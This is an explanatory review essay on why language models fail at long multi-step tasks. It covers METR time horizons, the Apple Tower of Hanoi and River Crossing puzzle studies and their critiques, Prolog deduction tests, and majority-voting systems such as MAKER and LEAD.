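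METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original 2025 paper. If the formula held for these tasks, each doubling would mean models had halved their error rate.

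The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were hard enough to challenge it. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, METR found that correcting a statistical mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

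Success on these tasks also doesn't carry over fully to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The November update added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard for its employees.

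Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from another index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the estimate.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

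In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's original results follow a rule much like LeCun's. According to this rule, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

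Each additional *h* minutes halves the chance of success, a rule that Ord found fitted the data well. He suggested that this may be because longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the rule would apply to other kinds of task.

Under the rule, an agent would be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half of the time. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half of the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

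METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, so nobody can check this directly. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. If more than 1% of the tasks had faulty instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent could score below 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%.

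There is good evidence that failures are less random than the rule implies. In six attempts at each task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Under Ord's rule, its chance of success on each attempt would be between 40% and 63%, so it would get the same result all six times on no more than about 7% of these tasks, rather than about two-thirds.

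A better explanation for much of the pattern is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some contain a problem that the agent can't solve however often it tries, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. If so, a constant failure rate could still describe the average over many tasks, but it would do little to explain why the agent fails at a particular one. The running-sum experiment is a cleaner test of compounding errors because every step in it is about equally hard.

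The measured 80% horizon also fits Ord's rule poorly. The rule would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's curve gives 25. Differences in difficulty would produce this kind of gap, since a few short but hard tasks are enough to lower the success rate at short task lengths. The comparison isn't decisive, because both numbers depend on the choice of fitted curve.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Ord's rule, by contrast, predicts that an agent with a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes would fail about 1% of two-minute tasks and 14% of half-hour ones.

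Chance still affects whether an agent completes a long task. Cotra reports that, of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. On the other ten it solved, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Cotra also questions whether very long tasks are single chains of steps. Debugging one fault is hard to divide between people, because each action depends on everything before it. But a project that takes a month can usually be divided into parts, and one that takes years almost always can. If someone can check each part separately, a mistake in one means redoing that part instead of losing the whole project. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because someone has to divide the project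 so precisely that no worker needs to understand the whole. Dividing a six-month project that way might take two months.

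## Why do models stray from an algorithm they have been given?

In the running-sum experiment, the models had instructions for every turn and still lost track of the total. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a similar but more surprising failure, in which reasoning models did no better at a puzzle after being given an algorithm that solves it. Critics blamed the experiment's design, and they were right on some points.

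### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles because they could make them harder in small steps and have a program check every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, a row has red checkers on the left, blue ones on the right and a gap between them. The player swaps the colours by sliding a checker into the gap or jumping it over one of the other colour, never moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

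| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy had fallen to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, *n* of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, *n* pairs | 11 for three pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, *n* blocks | roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks |

The researchers mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of them that did not reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times.

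On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. Near the size at which they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Adding the algorithm to the prompt barely changed the size at which the models failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

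### Was there room for the answer?

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the experiment had measured how much the models could write. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. An early draft assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this. At a more realistic 10 tokens per move, the solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12. The list first exceeds the limit at 13 disks.

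Lawsen then changed the argument, suggesting that models that failed despite having enough room might have stopped early to keep their answers short. In one user's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the first wrong move usually comes early. With eight disks, it came at about move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at about move 100 of 1,023. This is a good reply to the claim that the models simply stopped, because a model that cuts its answer short should make only correct moves until it stops. But it doesn't rule out that the models skipped the careful work in their chain of thought and wrote down the moves from a rough idea of the pattern, which would also produce early mistakes.

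In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail because their answers are too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached in the last one. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. This is strong evidence that the length of the answer was not the main problem, although they made only ten attempts at each size.

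### Crossings that nobody can make

The clearest mistake in the original paper was scoring models on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat for three people, at most five pairs can get across. The researchers also tested six or more pairs with this boat and counted every attempt as a failure. As Lawsen pointed out, a model that recognised the puzzle as impossible would have scored zero.

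The revised paper leaves out these cases. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion still holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, sometimes as early as the fourth crossing. They suggest that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with a boat for two, which can carry at most three pairs across. It also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles involve no difficult choices, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So most of the models Apple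 tested did fail with three pairs, but this was not a limit on reasoning models in general.

### Did the models need the algorithm?

Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models probably knew the algorithm before Apple gave it to them. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models usually wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. If a model can already write the algorithm, adding it to the prompt should make little difference.

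To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Supplying an algorithm again made no meaningful difference. But this algorithm was a search that involved trying every legal move and going back whenever the model got stuck, so the model still had to discover which moves led to the solution.

Checker Jumping can be solved with a short recipe. Each colour has at most one legal move at any moment, so the only choice is which colour to move. With four checkers of each colour, red makes one move, blue two, red three, blue four, red four, blue four, red three, blue two and red one, for the required total of 24. Because the researchers didn't give the models this recipe, the Checker Jumping result provides little evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

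The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative, and the two sides' evidence on it is consistent. The models could write a correct program for the puzzle, but even when given the algorithm, they could not carry it out themselves for a few hundred moves. Apple's version of the algorithm may have made this harder than necessary. To move eight disks, it first moves seven to the spare peg, which means first moving six, and so on, so the model has to remember several unfinished tasks at once. A simpler method needs only the current position. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes one peg further in the same direction, and on every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Giving models this method instead would show how much of the difficulty came from remembering unfinished tasks.

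### Why accuracy fell so suddenly

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate would produce a sudden drop. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, it made one about every 150 moves, and its accuracy at other sizes would be:

| Disks | Moves | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
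| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1's accuracy fell to about zero at nine disks, close to this prediction. If the true success rate were 3%, there would be a more than 40% chance that all 25 attempts failed.

Shojaee and colleagues offered one experiment against this kind of explanation, in which R1 still failed at eight disks with its temperature set to zero. But this setting removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and the model's most probable moves can still be wrong. Attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so 25 of them provide little more information than one.

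Claude's results are harder to explain with a constant error rate per move. It solved almost every puzzle with five disks and almost none with eight. If it solved at least 90% of the five-disk puzzles, a constant error rate would have let it solve at least 42% of the eight-disk ones. That rate must have risen as the puzzle grew. This could be because a larger position is harder to track, because the model reasoned less about each move, or because its early mistakes led to more.

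The Apple paper still supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a procedure they knew for more than about a hundred moves, and some put less effort into the puzzles they failed. The evidence does not show that this limit applies to all reasoning models, or that the models had no understanding of the method.

### A procedure with every step spelled out

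Arithmetic offers a fairer test of execution, because the prompt can state every step and leave nothing to discover. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wrote 55,000 such procedures with between 5 and 95 steps. Each starts with two numbers, *S*₁ and *S*₂. With *S*₁ = 5 and *S*₂ = 8, one of the shortest goes:

- *S*₃ = *S*₁ + *S*₂ = 13
- *S*₄ = *S*₂ × *S*₃ = 104
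- *S*₅ = *S*₄ / *S*₂ = 13
- *S*₆ = *S*₅ − *S*₂ = 5
- *S*₇ = *S*₂ × *S*₆ = 40

The model is given the instructions but not the results, and has to return the last value. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It fell further when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest value.

Large numbers explain part of the decline. Some multiplications produced results around 10¹⁹⁰, and the scoring still required a match to three decimal places. But accuracy also fell when every value stayed below 100, from about 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest.

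All 15 models tested were publicly downloadable, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model. The strongest did far better than the average on simple procedures. In the table below, "simple" means that the inputs were decimals between 0 and 1, and each step combined the latest value with *S*₂, using either addition alone or a mixture of operations.

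| Model | Parameters | All procedures | Simple procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60.0% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 56.6% | 96.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | 56.3% | 98.7% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 7 billion | 49.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 42.9% | 74.6% |
| Sarvam-30B | 30 billion | 12.1% | 21.2% |

The last column covers only stored replies that showed intermediate values, which leaves 272 for gpt-oss-120b and 773 for Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek-V3.2's figure is more reliable because it comes from 2,000 replies. The model got every step right in 99.3% of them, which implies roughly one error in 7,000 steps, since the procedures averaged 50 steps. It scored 56.6% on all procedures, which shows how much its accuracy depended on the numbers being small and on the value it needed being the latest one.

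The fall in average accuracy, from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% at 95 steps, is a poor guide to any one model. A single model that started at 63% and made independent errors at a constant rate would get fewer than one in a thousand 95-step procedures right. The average combines models that almost never fail on addition with models that fail on nearly everything.

Panda and colleagues also checked the steps that the models wrote down. As in the running-sum experiment, they counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values. In the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of the procedure completed before the first error fell from 89% in 5-step procedures to 28% in 95-step ones. Most first errors were slips in arithmetic, some of which were only rough rounding. But the share of first errors that came from using the wrong value, swapping two values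 or skipping a step rose from 22.5% in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Many of the longer replies also contained fewer steps than the procedure, or no final answer. Missing answers made up 29% of the failures at 5 steps and 43% at 95.

The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It required the models to show all intermediate steps but also to output only the answer, and the scoring counted the first answer in the reply. In one example, Olmo-3-7B answered 42, the number given in the prompt to illustrate the format. The instructions could therefore partly explain Olmo's overall score of 2%. This matters less for the comparison between short and long procedures, because the prompt was otherwise the same for both.

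### Easy steps in a long problem

*LongCoT* (Motwani and colleagues, 2026) also requires models to work out the order of the steps. It contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can do each step on its own, but the steps depend on one another, and solving a problem takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

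More recently, Zhang and Khattab's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, an easier set of 500 problems. It also ran the model differently, letting it write and run programs and hand parts of a problem to further copies of itself. GPT-5.2 solved 50.6% of the problems, including 93% of those in chess but only 5.6% of those in mathematics. Many attempts at the mathematics and computer science problems failed because GPT-5.2 wrote a program that tried every possibility and ran out of time. It also rarely checked the answers its copies returned.

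Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the records of these attempts and write some advice for the prompt. With this advice, the same system solved 65.6%. Some of the gain might not carry over to new problems, because Claude Code had read attempts at the test problems. Programs also do part of the work in this system, so its score isn't comparable with the launch scores. But GPT-5.2's parameters didn't change between the two runs, so a large part of the original trouble was how it organised the work.

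### Telling the causes apart

A model can give a wrong final answer because it loses track of the state, runs out of room, cuts tedious work short or lacks a workable plan. To tell these causes apart, researchers must look at where an attempt goes wrong, or remove one possible cause and repeat the test.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about lost state. In Prolog, a programming language for logic, a rule might be that p(*X*, *Y*) is true if q(*Y*, *X*) and s(*X*) are both true. To prove p(1, 2), we then have to prove q(2, 1) and s(1). Each of these may have its own rule, so we continue until we reach statements that the prompt lists as facts. Each statement has only one rule, so there are no choices to make. A Prolog program solves even the largest problem in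 half a second.

The models had to decide whether a statement was provable, so guessing would be right half the time. For most of the eight models, accuracy was close to chance once the longest chain of rules had more than ten links. GPT-5.5 was 67% accurate at 20 links, and Claude Opus 4.7 was near 50% at 22. The eight did not include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which did so well on long sums.

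Most of the wrong answers called a provable statement unprovable. At 22 links, DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed that 97 of the 100 provable statements lacked necessary support that was in the prompt. GPT-5.5 typically started its reasoning correctly and then reported that a fact was missing when it was there. When GPT-5.5 correctly called a statement unprovable, it named the fact that was actually missing in only 34 of 84 cases. This figure is rough, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning and GPT-5.5 itself did most of the sorting.

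A longer chain also means a longer prompt, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment with four open models in which every prompt had about 2,600 tokens. When the models only had to check whether a single fact was present, accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 99.1% when the prompt had about 130 tokens. When they had to follow ten links in the longer prompt, accuracy was 68%. Finding a fact in a long prompt and following a chain of links are therefore separate difficulties, and both lower accuracy.

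*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found that making models write down the full state after each step did not raise the level of complexity at which they failed. Writing the state down can't help much if the model copies it wrongly or later reads the wrong part of it.

Running out of tokens is the easiest cause to identify, because the reply breaks off. Qwen3.5 models often used up their 82,000 tokens in the Prolog test, even on problems only 2,500 tokens long. The other models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which may also have affected them on the longest problems. These problems were about 62,000 tokens long, and the proof used every rule and fact in them, so writing out each step would probably have taken more tokens than the limit allowed. But most models were already failing on far shorter problems.

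It is much harder to show that a model declined tedious work it could have done. In the Prolog test, most models' chains of thought stopped getting longer as the problems grew, and "unprovable" became their usual answer. The models may have given up, but a model that searches for a fact and misses it would also answer "unprovable". The useful test is to ask for so little at a time that the model has no tedious work to avoid. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with Tower of Hanoi, Gemini still failed at eight disks, so unwillingness to write a long answer can't have been the only cause there.

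Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found a failure that looks more like a missing plan. They had two copies of Gemini take turns at Tower of Hanoi, each adding a few moves to the other's. The pair began to struggle with only four disks. The models kept using many tokens and most of their moves were legal, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Giving a model a plan does not always help. Zhang and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on its own, without programs or copies of itself, using advice on how to divide up the problems similar to what they had given the full system. Although they revised this advice more often than they had for the full system, the model generally did worse than with the ordinary prompt. Their explanation is that it recognised the right way to divide the problem but could not keep track of the parts in a single chain of thought. Similar advice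 had worked when separate calls handled the parts. An earlier system used separate calls much more extensively, completing more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves by asking for one move at a time.

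## Can many unreliable steps make a reliable whole?

MAKER, the system that completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves, used a small language model that made a mistake roughly once in a thousand moves. On its own, the model would have had almost no chance of getting that far. MAKER succeeded with the same model by running it several times for every move and using a program to compare the answers, which is an old way of building dependable computers from parts that fail.

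### Three copies and a vote

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could give correct results if every part in it sometimes failed. His basic idea was to build three copies of the machine, give them the same input and accept the output that at least two of them agreed on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the majority is wrong with probability

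3η² − 2η³.

Copies that fail 1% of the time would give a wrong majority only about 0.03% of the time.

The part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann showed that if it fails at least one time in six, the output after enough stages is no better than a coin toss, even with repeated voting. With better parts, the error rate levels off. For example, if each part fails 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10%, however long the chain of operations. But the construction he could prove correct needed much better parts than this, and it tripled in size with every extra stage. A machine 20 stages deep would have needed about 3.5 billion parts, so he called the method impractical and designed a different one.

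Engineers mostly stopped worrying about how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts when the parts improved. According to *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), the chips that run commercial AI models use a voltage high enough to make their logic gates behave almost identically, which takes considerable energy. Satellites still often carry three copies of a system and use the majority result.

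### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Its system, MAKER, splits the puzzle so that each call to the model makes only one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the new position, which an ordinary program puts into the next prompt. No prompt contains a long history, so earlier mistakes can't make new ones more likely in the way Sinha and colleagues observed.

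The strategy simply alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move, so the model has no unfinished tasks to remember. Apple's researchers supplied a more demanding algorithm, so some of MAKER's advantage over their results may come from better instructions.

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted and asks again.

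To work out how often such a vote goes wrong, suppose that each reply is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. A vote that the right answer wins after *j* wrong replies must contain *j* + *k* right ones, so any particular order of replies has probability *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a vote that the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *j* is. The chance that the vote picks the right move is therefore

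1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and the chance that it does so for all *s* moves is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With 20 disks, *s* is 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575. The formula then gives these chances of finishing without a single error:

| Accuracy of one reply | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

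Even a model that is right only 90% of the time would have about a 98% chance of finishing with *k* = 8.

### Why a few votes are enough

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead, *k*, by one vote divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99, so the system can handle a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. To have at least a 90% chance of finishing, it needs a lead of 4 votes for a million moves, 5 for a hundred million and 7 for a trillion. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

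The total number of replies is also modest. A vote takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) replies on average, so with *k* = 4 and 99% accuracy, the million-move puzzle needs about 4.3 million. MAKER avoids the very rapid growth in von Neumann's construction because an ordinary program, which almost never fails, counts the votes and stores the result.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar rule for a simpler kind of vote, in which the system collects a fixed number of replies and takes the most common one. The right answer can come up less than half the time, as long as it is more likely than each wrong answer. The number of replies required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong one, so halving that gap quadruples the number of replies.

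Giving each call only one move is essential. If a call had to make 500 moves at 99% accuracy each, fewer than one reply in 150 would get every move right. Nearly all the wrong replies would differ from one another, so the system would need very many replies before any answer became clearly more common than the rest.

### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models on a sample of moves to estimate what the full puzzle would cost with each. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors per move but would have cost much more. They set *k* to 3, which by their estimate would give at least a 95% chance of success. They sampled the first reply for each move at a temperature of 0 and the others at 0.1.

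MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. We can't estimate its success rate precisely from one run, but the number of undecided moves also shrank exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicts.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and disk 2 was at the end of one peg's list, so it was free to move. In some replies, the model read that list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies placed disk 13 in different places in the new list, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more replies afterwards. But the case shows that a model can repeat the same mistake on one input even if it rarely makes mistakes overall.

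Discarding suspicious replies helped with this problem. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move even though disk 1 was on top of it, found three legal moves instead of one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens. Such replies were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two replies would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened on far more moves when the researchers kept long replies and repaired bad formatting, and on fewer when they discarded replies more strictly.

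The format check rejected any position in which the disks from 1 to 20 did not each appear exactly once, so the program caught some wrong answers, not just formatting errors, before the vote. Because MAKER checks part of the model's work, its record doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini can do a million moves by itself.

### What the formula takes for granted

The researchers supplied the strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of MAKER, describes the achievement as flawless execution of "a known plan". The researchers used the puzzle to test execution separately from planning, and accept that a short program could solve it.

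Meyerson and colleagues also knew in advance how to divide the task. A Tower of Hanoi solution consists of moves, and the position contains everything the next model call needs. Many tasks don't divide so obviously. In a preliminary experiment, they let copies of gpt-4.1-mini suggest how to split up multiplications and vote on the suggestions. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit by five-digit problem right and reached 95% on six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but textbooks already describe good ways to divide up multiplication.

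Finally, the formula assumes that errors are independent and that every move is about equally hard. Both assumptions were nearly true in Tower of Hanoi, but they fit other tasks less well. In two runs on the same 10,000 sample Hanoi moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice.

### When copies make the same mistake

Software engineers learned about shared errors long before language models existed. In the 1980s, some safety systems ran several programs written by different people and took a vote, on the assumption that the programs would fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals came from a threatening object, and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson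 then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in knowledge. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student had forgotten one of these cases.

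Replies from one language model have more in common than programs by different students, because they come from the same parameters and usually the same prompt. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which discusses voting in competition mathematics, uses a formula for how much information *N* such votes contain:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two replies. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. The paper also tried giving each voter a different strategy for solving the problem, but this did not help.

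When the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make the result worse. Suppose the model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. By MAKER's formula, a vote with *k* = 3 has a 23% chance of being right, and one with *k* = 10 has less than a 2% chance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) finds that votes usually settle within a few dozen replies, after which more replies only increase confidence in the leading answer, right or wrong.

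Combining different models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a set of multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. These tests mostly concern knowledge, where an attractive wrong option can mislead all the models, but evidence from another of Apple's puzzles suggests that slips in a mechanical procedure are often no more random.

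### Hard steps in a short puzzle

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested MAKER's kind of voting on Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which two rows of coloured checkers change places. As in MAKER, the prompt included a strategy, and each call made one move and wrote out the new position. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. Pushkin and Abbé compared this with their own method, LEAD, which sometimes asks the model to look several moves ahead. These are the percentages of puzzles solved in 50 attempts at each size:

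| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |

Voting had worked for a million Tower of Hanoi moves, but here it failed within a few hundred. Length can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 288 moves and none with 255. The errors were concentrated on a few steps. Most steps had an error rate close to zero, but on the worst ones the models were wrong more than half the time, and then voting makes a wrong answer more likely. By contrast, in Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

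The models usually picked the right move in Checker Jumping but then wrote down the new position incorrectly. When a move added a checker to a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to include one too many. Tower of Hanoi avoids this difficulty because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test this.

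Their comparison also leaves out MAKER's discarding of suspicious replies, which they doubt would catch errors a model makes consistently. But a check like MAKER's might catch them in this case. A program that rejects positions with a missing disk could just as easily reject a board with a missing or extra checker. The table is therefore good evidence against relying on votes alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

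### Looking a few moves ahead

LEAD first prompts the model several times for the next move. If all the replies agree, it accepts that move. If they don't, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. If the sequence from the earlier position doesn't begin with the move already made there, LEAD discards it and prompts again. Each remaining sequence's move at the disputed step counts as a vote, and LEAD continues until one move is three votes ahead.

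A model can be much more reliable at a step when it starts from an earlier position than when it starts at the step itself. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Starting from a different position changes the prompt, so the model is less likely to repeat the same error.

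Further tests with o4-mini on the 13-checker puzzle support this explanation. The full method solved 76% of the puzzles. It solved 28% when the sequences stopped at the disputed step instead of continuing past it, and none when all the sequences started from the current position. Continuing past the disputed step therefore helped, but only when the sequences had more than one starting point.

LEAD can still fail if all the first replies give the same wrong answer, because it then never looks ahead. To prevent this in GPT-5.2's largest puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first replies to 70. Each attempt then used about 43 million tokens for 323 moves, or roughly 135,000 tokens per move.

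They also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might work better here than it did on Colombian law.

### Carrying numbers through 196 calls

In MAKER and LEAD, a program keeps track of the position and starts each call afresh. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026), Pai and Xian tested whether a model can keep track by itself. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 32-character fingerprint. MD5 keeps four numbers, each up to about 4.3 billion, and updates them in 64 rounds. Changing one digit at any point spoils the result, and nobody can guess the fingerprint without doing the calculation.

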